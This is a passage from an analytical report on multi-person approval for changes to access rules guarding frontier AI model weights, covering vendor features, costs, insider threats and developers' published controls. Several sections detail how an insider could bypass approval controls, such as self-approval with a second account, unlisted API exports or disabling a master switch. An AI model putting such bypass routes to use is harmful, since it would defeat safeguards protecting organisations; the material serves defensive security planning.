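Each of these platforms normally lets one administrator act alone, so requiring two people for a rule change is a higher bar than the platform's usual one. At a developer that already requires two people to read weights, requiring two to change the access rule only matches the bar for ordinary access. The products therefore support requiring more than one person to change the rule, but they are much weaker evidence that changing it should take more people than using it.

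### A second person or a second login

All of these features count accounts rather than people. Google offers its approval feature to customers with two or more super administrator accounts, but one employee commonly holds more than one, perhaps a daily account and a spare for emergencies. That employee can approve their own request. One person appears to have done this in Kawabata's test, whose write-up describes signing in as the requester and then as the approver.

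Multi-factor authentication does not show that two accounts belong to different people. Snowflake requires approvers to use it, which makes their accounts harder to steal but does not stop a dishonest employee with two accounts from approving their own request. AWS had a related gap. Someone who managed the user directory could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place, so AWS (2026) added emailed one-time codes for approvers in February.

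Snowflake's settings can let one administrator act alone even when each person has a single account. Kawabata reports that, by default, a requester who is also on the approver list may vote for their own request. The default quorum of two still requires a second vote, but if a customer lowers the quorum to one and leaves self-approval on, an approver can approve their own request without anyone else. Snowflake promised in its announcement that every protected operation would have at least one additional approver, but that configuration doesn't require one. Kawabata recommends turning self-approval off, keeping the quorum at two or more, and choosing approvers who do not make requests.

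A second login still gives someone about to make a mistake a chance to reread the change, and Google names accidental changes as one of the things its feature prevents. It also stops a thief who has taken over only one of the two accounts. But the second approval protects against an insider only if it comes from another person, which the company has to verify itself. It can do this by matching each approver's account to an employment record and handing over hardware keys in person. Without this administrative work, a 2-of-6 quorum offers very little protection against an insider.

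### Dangerous changes that are not on the list

The main objection to a short list is that it will leave something out, as Google's did. The original six settings did not include domain-wide delegation, which can open every employee's mail and files to a single program. Google (2024) added it in August, four months after launch. Until then, a company that had turned on the approval requirement needed two people to relax two-step verification, but one super administrator could still give a program access to everyone's mail.

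Some gaps probably remain. Google's table has no entry for making someone a super administrator. An insider who already has that role could apparently promote a second account they control and use it to approve their own requests, including those for changes on the list.

An administrator may also be able to get the result of a listed action through an unlisted one. In December 2025, Google added exports from Vault, its tool for retaining and searching employees' data, to the list of actions that can need approval. Google (2025) exempted exports that a program starts through Vault's programming interface, to avoid disrupting customers' automated work. An administrator who knows how to use that interface can thus get the same data without a second person. Kawabata notes a milder case at Snowflake, where the software may not block edits to a network policy that is not yet in use. An administrator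 could loosen such a policy and then ask for approval to put it into use, and an approver who did not open the policy might not see what it now allowed.

Vendors publish their lists, so an attacker can read them and look for a change they leave out. Gaps in the lists are therefore more serious than they would be if the only danger were a careless administrator occasionally making an unlisted change.

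Defenders of the short list can reply that unlisted changes still get ordinary review. At a company where one colleague checks every rule change, a gap in the list lowers C from three to two, and an insider still needs one willing approver to reach the weights. The objection is much stronger where unlisted changes need nobody's agreement, because each gap then lowers C to one. A short list is therefore safe only if everything that could expose the weights already requires at least two people, and the cloud products do not provide that minimum themselves.

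The list can also define changes by their effects, although the vendors mostly name commands. North Pole Security, a security vendor, lets customers attach a condition to each protected command, so that deleting one rule needs approval and deleting another doesn't. If the software can't determine whether the condition applies, it requires approval, which is a sensible default because a doubtful case then leads to a short wait. However, customers can let programs that sign in with a key skip approval, which leaves the same gap as in Google's Vault exports.

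A company could go further and reverse the list, requiring the higher bar for every access-rule change unless it has judged that type of change harmless, such as removing a departed employee. An omission from this list would cause delay, whereas a type of change missing from the short list could allow a theft. If 300 of the 400 monthly edits were of harmless types, approvers would still have to read 100, compared with 12 under the short list. This is not far from requiring the higher bar for every change, and much of the reduction in approvers' work would be lost.

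Frontier developers may find the objection easier to answer than Google does, because Google has to guess which settings are dangerous for a very large number of organizations. A developer can start with the few things it most wants to protect, such as the storage that holds its weights, and list every setting that affects who can reach them. To do that, it must know who has privileged access. An organization that lacks that knowledge, as the NSA did in 2013, could not write a reliable list.

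## The case against a higher bar: cost, delay and workarounds

A developer could instead require the same approval for a rule change as for ordinary access. If a researcher needs one colleague's agreement to read the weights, an administrator would need one colleague's agreement to edit the rule that protects the weights. Both actions would then take two people, and the dispute is about whether requiring a third for rule changes would add enough protection to justify the trouble.

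The earlier made-up figures support this position, since requiring a third person cut the total risk by only 0.4 points. Its supporters would rather put the effort into other defenses. Automated checks can test each proposed edit against fixed conditions and block any that would let someone read the weights without a colleague's approval. Alerts can reach the security team and the six approvers within seconds of somebody lowering a quorum or turning off a log. Software or an on-call engineer can quickly restore the approved settings, which limits how long a bad edit stays in force.

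The checks are the strongest of these, because they run on every edit and delay it by only seconds. But they catch only the conditions somebody thought to write down. Somebody can also edit the checks, so changes to them need at least the same two-person approval as changes to the rules. Alerts and reversal work well against carelessness but less well against theft, because restoring the rule does not bring the weights back.

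### What an extra approver costs

Suppose a developer makes 200 access-rule changes a month and requires one more approver for each. The approver spends 10 minutes per change opening the request, reading the rule and getting back to other work. The administrator waits four hours on average, because the approver may be in a meeting or asleep in another time zone. The extra approvals take about 33 hours of approvers' time a month and add 800 hours of waiting. If only 5% of the changes need the extra approver, the totals fall to under 2 hours of approvers' time and 40 hours of waiting.

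Administrators do other things during the 800 hours of waiting, so the company loses less than 800 hours of work. The delay does the most harm when it stops somebody else from working, such as a new hire who cannot open the project's files. If one wait in four does this, the company loses 200 hours a month, more than one employee's working time, but if only one in forty does, it loses 20 hours and will hardly notice. A four-hour average can also come from many approvals that take minutes and a few that take from Friday evening until Monday, which are the ones people remember.

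Delay can also weaken security. If 60 of the 200 changes remove access from people who have left or moved to another team, a four-hour wait on each adds up to 240 hours a month of access that the company has already decided to end. A company can avoid this delay by exempting removals from the higher bar, but an edit that removes one group and adds another is harder to exempt because it both tightens and loosens the rule.

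Some changes cannot wait for approval. In its text on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. Theft of weights is a different kind of emergency, but the same reasoning applies. An administrator who sees an intruder copying files at 3 a.m. should not have to wake two colleagues before closing the storage location. A company could let one administrator close access alone and require approval only to reopen it. A malicious administrator could then stop everybody's work for a while, but could not get the weights that way.

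### Formal approval of software changes

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of requiring approval comes from software development. DORA, a research program that Google acquired, surveys people who build and run software about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure (the "change fail rate").

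DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) reports that heavyweight approval processes hurt both speed and stability. Its example is the change approval board, which decides whether other people's changes may go ahead. A clearly understood change process was associated with better speed and stability and less burnout. About 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey, and DORA had collected more than 31,000 responses over six years.

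Redgate, a company that sells database tools, quotes a passage from the report in which DORA's researchers say they expected that more formal approval might go with a lower change fail rate, but found no evidence that it did. They also expected extra approvals to slow teams down and lead them to release larger batches of changes less often, and the data supported this. Larger batches are riskier because more can go wrong at once. The researchers had found much the same a year earlier. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that approval from outside the team went with slower releases and slower recovery, and had no correlation with the change fail rate. It concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process, in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

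Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, which is based on a survey, also found that the firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing and automated risk reduction, wrote their changes in code, and used much less manual approval. Both companies sell automation tools, so they had a commercial interest in that finding.

Even for ordinary software, this evidence is limited because the surveys rely on people describing their own teams and the results are correlations. For example, a company may create an approval board because it has had several bad outages.

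The results are harder to apply to access rules, because DORA counts a change as a failure when it breaks the service. If an administrator quietly lowers a quorum to steal something, the change works as intended and would improve the team's change fail rate. The surveys therefore cannot show whether an extra approver stops an insider. They are relevant to careless administrators, but they give no reason to expect a committee to catch more mistakes than a colleague would.

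The finding about batches probably does carry over. If every edit means a four-hour wait, an administrator has a reason to save up a week's edits and submit them together. The approver then reads a list of forty lines and can easily miss the one that matters. A dishonest administrator could make such lists on purpose to hide an edit.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says that approval works best as peer review during development, with automation to detect and prevent bad changes. For access rules, this means review by one colleague plus software checks, which is close to the one-level position. DORA's surveys are therefore evidence against sending routine edits to a distant board, but much weaker evidence against asking a second knowledgeable colleague to review ten dangerous edits a month.

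### How employees get around security rules

A burdensome rule may also fail to protect anything if people find ways around it. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits they expected for themselves. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a limit, which they call the compliance budget, and that compliance declines beyond it. They advise organizations to use this budget where compliance matters most.

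Seventeen interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how often. *Comply or die is dead* (2013) covers 126 employees and identifies the conflict between security and productive work as a reason for not complying. It still relies on employees' own explanations, and people may blame a rule rather than admit they didn't make the effort to follow it.

Unlike these employees, who can ignore a policy against sharing passwords, administrators cannot ignore software that blocks a change until somebody approves it. But they know the system better than anyone and can look for an easier route that is still permitted. The most tempting is to ask for too much the first time. An administrator who expects to add a dozen people to the model-testing group over the next few months, and to wait four hours for each, could add their whole department of sixty in a single request.

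In the earlier made-up example with 20 eligible researchers, the chance that at least one of them and at least one approver were compromised was about 1.1%. The chance rises to about 1.6% if the administrator adds only the twelve people who need access, and to about 3.2% if the administrator adds all sixty. That difference of 1.6 points is four times the reduction from adding the third approver. One broad grant, made to avoid a queue, can therefore reduce security by more than the extra approver improved it.

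Broad permissions also tend to last. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested access to patient records at four hospital trusts in 2014. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, describes managers who gave staff standard roles with little assessment of what each person needed. None of the trusts had a routine for removing permissions when staff changed jobs internally, and some employees had permissions they did not know about. In two of the trusts, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. The auditors did not trace any of this to slow approvals, so the findings are evidence that excess access persists but only a hint about why it arises. Borrowed logins undermine a two-person approval rule, since one person can then give both approvals.

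### Emergency access that became routine

Staff can also get around a slow approval by using an emergency procedure, and hospitals have a lot of experience with these. Their record systems normally show clinicians only their own patients' records. Because a doctor may urgently need another patient's record, many systems let staff open it after giving a reason, and log what they did.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of one such hospital system. They thought staff used the exception too often and too widely for it to count as one. In a single month, 43% of the 12,258 users invoked it more than 295,000 times in total, an average of about 56 times each. Staff used it to open about 54% of 99,352 patients' records that month. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were preset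 or uninformative.

Riksrevisjonen found similar problems eight years later. At all four trusts, the software required a reason but accepted any word or character. Employees told the auditors that the preset reasons did not fit their work. Oslo University Hospital reported more than 100 million record lookups a year, while the University Hospital of North Norway had checked its logs 45 times in three years. The trusts said that checking logs by hand was unlikely to reveal snooping. One trust, in Bergen, did review its staff's use of emergency access every month. Usually only doctors there had this access.

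Hospital drug cabinets offer a closer parallel to an approval rule. The cabinets are locked and computerized, and a pharmacist normally checks an order before a nurse can take the medicine out, but an override lets the nurse skip that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on the cabinets, cites several studies in which nurses used overrides too often and for needs that were not urgent. The causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about when the rules allowed an override.

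The hospital studies are relevant to AI developers because they show that people routinely use an exception when it is quicker than the normal route and nobody reads the reasons they give. The studies do not imply that half of a developer's rule changes would go through its emergency account. Hospitals have thousands of users who need records within seconds, and refusing access can kill a patient. A developer has perhaps ten administrators, few of whose edits are urgent. The hospital logs also record the use of access, whereas edits to access rules are far rarer.

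The same studies also pose a problem for the one-level position, which relies on logs and later review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one university health system recorded over 4 million accesses in a single week, far more than anyone could read. The paper proposes software that finds a legitimate reason for each access, such as the patient's appointment with that doctor, and leaves people to examine only the accesses it cannot explain. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) compared several machine-learning methods for detecting suspicious behavior, but tested them on simulated logs, so it is uncertain how well they work on real staff.

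Logs of reads are hard to review because of their volume, but one person can read a log of 200 rule changes a month. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, half the time the extra approver would need, and it doesn't delay any changes. A developer could therefore realistically review every rule change the next morning. This would catch a careless edit and identify a dishonest administrator, though possibly after the model weights had been stolen.

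### Approvals given without reading

Requiring more approvals does not guarantee that anyone examines the change. Security staff call the habit of approving everything "approval fatigue". According to sysdesign-wiki, an anonymous engineering site, the UK's financial regulator found that change approval boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The source is weak, and the figure is ambiguous. A board might approve nearly everything because nobody reads the proposals, or because engineers who expect scrutiny withdraw their worst ones before review.

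Better evidence comes from code review, where records show whether the reviewer wrote anything. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

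The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated review made up much of the difference and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

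A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. He et al. also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the likelihood that they would follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Defenders of one-level review can fairly cite this, because the company reviewed less and nothing visibly broke. But engineers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and nobody would notice that a quorum had dropped from two approvers to one until somebody exploited it. The company was also unusual, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may not see the same growth.

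Two more papers suggest that the pattern is wider than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, which the paper treats as suggestive of reduced attention. Among developers who run many AI agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author fell from about 50% to under 30%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, tested whether developers who used or encountered AI review had less difficulty with the volume of work. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes this difficulty, though busy teams may have been the first to adopt it.

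These findings apply directly to developers that keep their access rules in code, as OpenAI does with its infrastructure settings. A rule change there arrives as a pull request, possibly in the same queue as everything else, and reviewers who are behind may approve it with as little comment as the rest. AI tools will presumably write more of these changes too, so they may not be as rare as assumed.

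Adding an approver can make bad edits more likely to get through. If an attentive reviewer catches a bad edit 60% of the time, two working independently would catch it 84% of the time. But if the second approval doubles everybody's queue and each reviewer's chance of catching the edit halves to 30%, the two together would catch it 51% of the time, less often than one attentive reviewer. The halving is an assumption that nobody seems to have measured for access rules, but the calculation shows why each approver's workload matters as much as the number of approvers per request.

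### Making the higher bar cheaper

Most of these costs depend on how a company runs its approvals. The result of the cost example changes considerably with the number of requests or how long they wait.

| Rule changes a month that need the extra approver | Average wait | Hours of attention | Hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 hours | 33 | 800 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 33 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 hours | Under 2 | 40 |
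| 10 | 30 minutes | Under 2 | 5 |

Faster approval only shortens the wait, but fewer requests also take less of approvers' attention and reduce approval fatigue. The evidence in this section is therefore strong against a higher bar for every change but weak against one for a short list of changes. For a short list, the added burden is a few hours a month, and the remaining objection is the earlier concern about dangerous changes that the list leaves out.

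Naming more approvers is the easiest way to shorten waits, but it brings back the risk of a large pool. A company could instead put two people from a small pool on call each day to answer requests within half an hour, as engineers already do for outages. A requester with an accomplice in the pool could still wait until the accomplice was on call.

A company can also make safe requests quicker than risky ones. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to behave securely when security is the default and acting insecurely takes more time or effort. For the model-testing group, software could let one colleague approve adding a named person for thirty days, and require the extra approver for adding a whole department or for any addition without an end date. The administrator who wanted to avoid a queue by adding sixty people would then wait longer for that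 request than for a narrow one.

Emergency access needs practice as well as a written procedure. If the company has never tried it, an administrator in a real crisis may find that one of the two key holders has left, and may then look for another way in. AWS advises testing approval teams every 90 days, and the company could test the emergency account just as often by having staff sign in, make a harmless change and record how long it took. The hospital studies suggest two further precautions. Someone who did not use the account should read the reason given for each use, since the software will accept a single full stop as a reason. The company should also count the uses. If administrators use the emergency account several times a month, the ordinary approvals are probably too slow, and speeding them up will do more good than reprimanding people.

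Publishing waiting times helps administrators plan and shows managers when the rota needs another person. If administrators can see that half of last month's approvals took under 20 minutes and the slowest took two days, they can submit routine changes early and have less reason to pad a request. But a published average can become a target, and the quickest way to meet it is to approve without reading. He and colleagues saw something similar at the company they studied, where the official count of completed pull requests reflected the gain in speed but not the decline in human review. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output. For access rules, a company could publish how often approvers asked a question or refused a request next to how long they took. It could also occasionally submit an obviously bad change to see whether anyone objects.

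## Whether administrators can get around the higher bar

A higher bar works only if the approvals come from the approvers themselves. An administrator who can vote in their names, replace them or switch off the requirement can change access rules alone. C, the number of people who must agree to a change, is then 1, whatever number the company has set.

### Voting in an approver's name

Approvers on Amazon Web Services (AWS) sign in through IAM Identity Center, its directory of a company's staff accounts. On February 2, 2026, AWS announced that they must also enter a one-time password to vote. It explained that the directory's administrators could otherwise impersonate them by resetting their credentials or changing which service verifies their identity. AWS reported no case of this.

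Suppose our company has a 3-of-5 approval team. On paper, changing an access rule takes four people, an administrator to propose the change and three approvers. Before February, one person who ran the directory and could propose changes might have cast all three votes.

When an approver chooses how to vote on a request, AWS now emails a six-digit code to the address in the directory, and the approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. Because AWS asks for the code only at the moment of voting, somebody who has taken over an approver's login can still read pending requests but cannot vote on them. An approver who receives a code without having voted can also tell that somebody else is using the account.

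The code proves only that the voter can read a particular mailbox. The fix therefore works only if the directory's administrators cannot read the approvers' mail, but in many companies the same IT team runs both the directory and the mail system. Some companies also let staff open their mail with the login they use for everything else, so an administrator who can reset that login could open the mailbox too. The fix also requires that an administrator cannot redirect the code by editing the address in the directory, and AWS did not say in its announcement how it handles a recently changed address. A company can reduce these risks by putting approvers' mail under different administrators and a separate login. It can also alert the approver and the security team, by some route other than email, whenever an approver's directory entry changes.

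Before AWS added the code, its *Set up Multi-party approval* (2025), a draft guide for its European cloud, strongly recommended an external identity provider, a separate service that holds passwords and checks sign-ins. With one in place, the directory's administrator cannot change an approver's password. But an administrator who can redirect sign-ins might still point them away from that provider, which may be why AWS added a check that does not depend on the sign-in. The external provider's own administrators can reset passwords, so the company must also keep them out of the approvers' email.

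On May 27, AWS (2026) announced the same requirement for votes on its isolated backup vaults. It applied automatically to both open and new requests. The timing is puzzling because in January the feature protected only operations on those vaults, so the February change should already have covered them. A cautious customer would assume that some votes before late May were cast without a code, and would ask the approvers to confirm that those votes were theirs.

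If different people run the directory and the mail, impersonating the approvers takes one administrator from each group. That is better than one person acting alone, but still fewer than the four people the company thinks it requires. Raising the quorum to 4 of 5 would not help, because the same two administrators could cast the fourth vote as well. If resetting an approver's login took two people and opening an approver's mailbox took two others, impersonation would take four people. A company with a quorum of three or more gains more from tightening control over the approvers' accounts than from adding approvers.

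### Who can change each layer

An approval system has other editable parts. For each one, a developer can ask who can change it and whether anyone else has to agree.

AWS calls an active approval team "self-protecting" because the team votes on changes to its own members and quorum. Before the team becomes active, however, one administrator chooses the approvers and the quorum, and could fill the team with friends or spare accounts. Once active, the team could block anyone else from changing that arrangement. The remedy is to have someone other than that administrator check the initial list of approvers.

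In Google Workspace, only super administrators can grant the power to review requests, according to Google, which describes no approval step for that grant. A super administrator could apparently get most protected changes approved by appointing a cooperative reviewer, though some changes need approval from a second super administrator. A company can limit the risk by having very few super administrators and notifying all of them when somebody gains the power to review.

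To turn off Amazon's multi-party approval feature, an administrator deletes the link between it and the staff directory. AWS blocks this while any approval team still has members who sign in through that link, according to its *Disable Multi-party approval* page. The administrator must delete those teams first, and an active team has to approve its own deletion, according to AWS's *Delete an approval team*.

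AWS describes one exception, in which deleting the directory itself can also delete the link and stop the teams from working. Protected operations should then freeze, because they run only after enough approvals and nobody can vote. An insider could cause considerable disruption this way but would not get a change through. A company can require two people for any deletion of the directory and alert the security team to any attempt.

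Google's instructions for turning off the approval requirement include no approval step, so one super administrator can apparently do it alone. Turning off the main switch also removes the requirement from individual settings, even where their own boxes stay ticked. Pending requests stay open, so an approver might not notice anything unusual. Google could fix this by adding the main switch to the list of settings that require approval. Until it does, a customer can send the log to a system that super administrators cannot edit and set up an automatic alert for changes to the switch.

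According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, organization-level guardrails have no effect on users or roles in the top-level account. They bind every account below it, including each account's root user, which has complete control of that account. Someone with enough power over the organization can also disable this type of guardrail, which detaches every such policy from every account. Turning the type back on does not reattach them, so this step is harder to hide than lowering a quorum and quietly restoring it.

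AWS acknowledges on its storage blog that guardrails and similar controls "still operate within a traditional single-approval framework", which one dishonest or compromised administrator could potentially get around. AWS was introducing its approval feature for backups at the time, so it had a commercial reason to stress the weakness, but it was also describing its own products.

A developer can make the top-level account matter less by keeping the weights, and nearly everything else, out of it. AWS's *Root Account Protection* recommends that two people ideally split the root user's password and second proof of identity, as with the emergency account. That split fails if one person can recover both. The registered email inbox and phone number can both be used to recover root credentials, so AWS advises giving control of the inbox to one group and the number to another. It also suggests requiring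 two or more people to open the place where the company stores the password.

These precautions cover only the root user. Other administrators may have roles in the same account, and the guardrails do not restrict them either. The company could give nobody a standing role there and require a colleague's approval for each temporary role. Every root sign-in should also trigger an alert, and AWS says recipients need to know how to check whether the sign-in was expected.

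If too few approvers remain to reach the quorum, the customer has to ask AWS for help. AWS's *Troubleshooting* describes a support ticket that identifies the approval team, states the business impact and gives an updated list of approvers. AWS reviews the case and, if it agrees, tells the customer how to recover the team. If the directory was deleted, the customer must name entirely new approvers.

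Someone at AWS can therefore help replace the people who guard the weights. AWS does not explain in that guide how it checks that a ticket comes from a person with the authority to send it, or how many of its staff must agree. A frontier developer is a large enough customer to ask for contract terms that, for example, list who may request a recovery and require AWS to call a second person on the list before acting. Encrypting the weights with keys kept outside the cloud would also limit what AWS staff could read, although the weights normally have to be decrypted to run the model.

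### Where the chain ends

Someone can edit the access rule, someone can change who approves that edit, and someone runs the directory that holds the approvers' accounts. This chain must end somewhere, and if it ends with one person who can act alone, that person can get around the higher bar. The company can prevent this by having a group approve changes to itself, by dividing the final powers among administrators, or by giving the final decision to an outsider.

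An Amazon approval team is safe from a lone administrator, but any group of members large enough to approve a request can also vote to remove the members who object. Three dishonest members of a 3-of-5 team could replace the other two and keep control indefinitely. If the team loses too many members, it depends on an outside party, AWS Support, to recover.

Splitting the remaining administrator powers between two groups is less burdensome because it adds no approvals to ordinary work. One group could run the directory and the other the approval rules, with neither able to do the other's job. But one person from each group, working together, could still get around the higher bar, however many approvals it requires. If both groups report to a manager who can reassign their duties, that manager may be able to do so alone. The company would need to require approval from someone outside that manager's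 team before anyone moves between the groups.

An outside party does not depend on the company's administrators for a login or a job. AWS goes partway towards this for its backup vaults. It advises keeping the approval team in a second organization and, in its storage blog, giving that organization its own identity provider. Somebody who takes over the company's main organization, including its top-level account, then gains no control over the approvers' logins. AWS notes that the company must share the team with its critical recovery accounts before a crisis.

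The approvers in AWS's scheme are still the company's own trusted staff. If one employee administers both organizations, the separation protects against a stolen account in the main organization but not against that employee. Protecting against that employee requires giving the second organization different administrators. An approver from another company would be more independent but would know less about whether a change made sense, and could also be dishonest.

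A developer can combine several safeguards. A team could approve changes to itself, administrators with no say over the access rules could run its members' logins and email, and an outside party could handle recovery. Getting around the higher bar would then take several people in different jobs. But this arrangement has more parts that can fail in an emergency, so the developer would have to rehearse it.

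### Approvers who are deceived

An approver can also use their own account and code to approve something they should have refused, and the one-time password doesn't prevent this. Grimes argues that a scam good enough to convince one administrator can convince two almost as easily. In his example, a chief executive keeps phoning to say that their multi-factor authentication has failed in the middle of a big deal and they need their account recovered, and the pressure works on both administrators. Grimes gives no data, and he writes for a company that sells training against such scams, but his reasoning is sound where both administrators hear the same story.

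Suppose a caller can fool one administrator 20% of the time. If a second administrator judged the story independently, the caller would fool both 4% of the time. But the second may assume the first has already checked, and so believe the story in half the cases where the first did. The caller then succeeds 10% of the time, so the second approval halves the risk instead of cutting it to a fifth. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for access-rule changes.

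The information that approvers see can make this worse. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, shows them the requester's identity and comments, but a requester who has been deceived will sincerely repeat the false reason. Google shows approvers the old setting beside the new one, which protects better because they can see what the change will do even if the reason for it is false. With either system, an approver can also call the person who supposedly wants the change, using a number from the company's own records. The two approvers should not rely on the same phone call.

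Stories like this work because they seem urgent, so a company can also counter them by making sure staff know that real emergencies go through the emergency account. A caller who demands an immediate change to an approval rule should then look suspicious. Software approvers can be misled too, and two copies of the same AI model probably count as one approver, since a request that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

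### Approvers who collude

A quorum can't stop a group large enough to fill it. But a higher bar forces a dishonest administrator to recruit others, and anyone approached might report it. Suppose the administrator approaches members of a five-person team one by one, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting the approach and a 45% chance of refusing and keeping quiet. The chance of finding one accomplice before anybody reports the administrator is about 9%, and the chance of finding two is under 1%.

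The administrator's real odds are probably better, because they would start with a close friend or someone who owes them a favor. Some approvers will also agree without being corrupt or deceived. An employee may find it awkward to refuse a change proposed by their own manager, and two busy colleagues can get into the habit of approving each other's requests. Neither case involves a conspiracy that someone could report. Choosing approvers who do not work for the requester helps with the first problem, and regularly comparing who approves whose requests can reveal the second.

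Collusion also becomes riskier if other people learn which changes were approved. Amazon does not email the outcome to approvers, so a company could send notice of every approved change to the whole team and to someone outside it, who can ask about anything that looks odd.

### Which insiders the bar stops

Whether the higher bar stops an insider depends mainly on what else that person controls. An administrator who can edit access rules, but has no power over the approvers' accounts or the top-level account, cannot change a protected rule alone. The same is true of an outsider who has stolen that administrator's login, and of a careless administrator, as long as the approver reads the request. These are probably the most common cases, because most administrators at a large developer do not control the approvers' accounts or the top-level account.

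The higher bar slows an insider who controls one of the systems it depends on. A directory administrator now needs help from somebody who can read the approvers' mail, and an administrator with a convincing pretext still has to present it to a second person. This gives colleagues time to notice, though perhaps not much, since Amazon's software carries out a change as soon as the last vote arrives. A company can give them more time by delaying when approved changes to critical rules take effect.

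The approval requirement does very little against a lone super administrator on Google Workspace, a person with sole control of the top-level cloud account, or enough colluding approvers to fill the quorum. The company can only hope to detect what they did, which works if they cannot alter the logs and somebody acts on the alerts. This may be enough for most settings, because the company can restore the old rule and dismiss the person who changed it. Detection is much less useful for model weights, which the insider may have copied before anybody reads the alert.

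## Where a frontier AI developer should set the higher bar

A developer has to decide in advance which changes to access rules need more than ordinary approval, because an alert may come too late to protect the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their controls, and outside groups have written standards for the industry. Most of this material is more specific about who must approve access to weights than about who must approve a change to the rules.

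### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic put its stricter security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its two-party control over the weights sets the number of people needed for access, A, at 2 and also requires a physical security key.

Anthropic's closest equivalent for rule changes is how it handles code changes. In the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, a designated team owns each critical part, and authors must sign their changes cryptographically. Anthropic does not say which changes need the additional reviews, or how many. If a routine change needs one reviewer and a sensitive one needs two, then C, the number of people needed for a rule change, would be 3 for sensitive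 changes, counting the author, which is one more than A. These numbers are a guess, and they apply to access rules only if Anthropic keeps those rules in these repositories. Still, Anthropic is applying the short-list position when it requires more review for some changes than for others.

To keep engineers productive, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to pull requests that colleagues have already approved. A developer copying this practice should have a person reread any update that touches an access rule, because an insider could get a harmless change approved and then add a dangerous line in a minor update.

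Some of these controls go back to non-binding plans from October 2024, which are on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy web page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned to use multi-party authorization and mandatory code review so that nobody would have persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. It also planned to define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review infrastructure changes. That review raises the bar by requiring approvers from elsewhere in the company, rather than a larger quorum. In May 2025 Anthropic listed security review of infrastructure changes among its measures but did not say whether the review covers every change.

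Anthropic also acknowledged that its remaining work in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception is itself an access rule. If a maintenance program may read the weights without a second person, then A is 1 for whoever controls that program. Granting an exception should therefore need at least as much approval as lowering the quorum.

The other gap concerns insiders. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop what it calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It left out sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Under this definition, all twenty researchers who may ask for the weights at our example company are sophisticated insiders, however little they know about security. An administrator who edits access rules but cannot request the weights is harder to classify,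 because she could perhaps make herself eligible. Until version 2.2 of the policy, in May 2025, Anthropic expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's two-party control still constrains sophisticated insiders, but the company does not claim that ASL-3 protects the weights well against them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports on its deployed models. By the end of May it had made three smaller revisions, which it summarizes as changes to capability thresholds, its procedure for updating risk assessments, and the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside reviews. None of the summaries mentions approval for weight access or for rule changes. The detailed account from May 2025 predates the rewrite, so Anthropic may have changed its controls since then.

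OpenAI requires multi-party approval both for access to weights and for merging infrastructure settings, so A and C are both at least 2 for those settings. This meets the minimum based on the count of people, provided that those settings include the approval system's own policies.

### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) defines five security levels, intended as a common scale for developers and governments, by the attackers each level should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs; SL2, professional but opportunistic hackers; SL3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders; SL4, most operations by leading state hacking groups; and SL5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The measures at each level come largely from interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND offers the measures as information for security teams, not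 as a complete standard.

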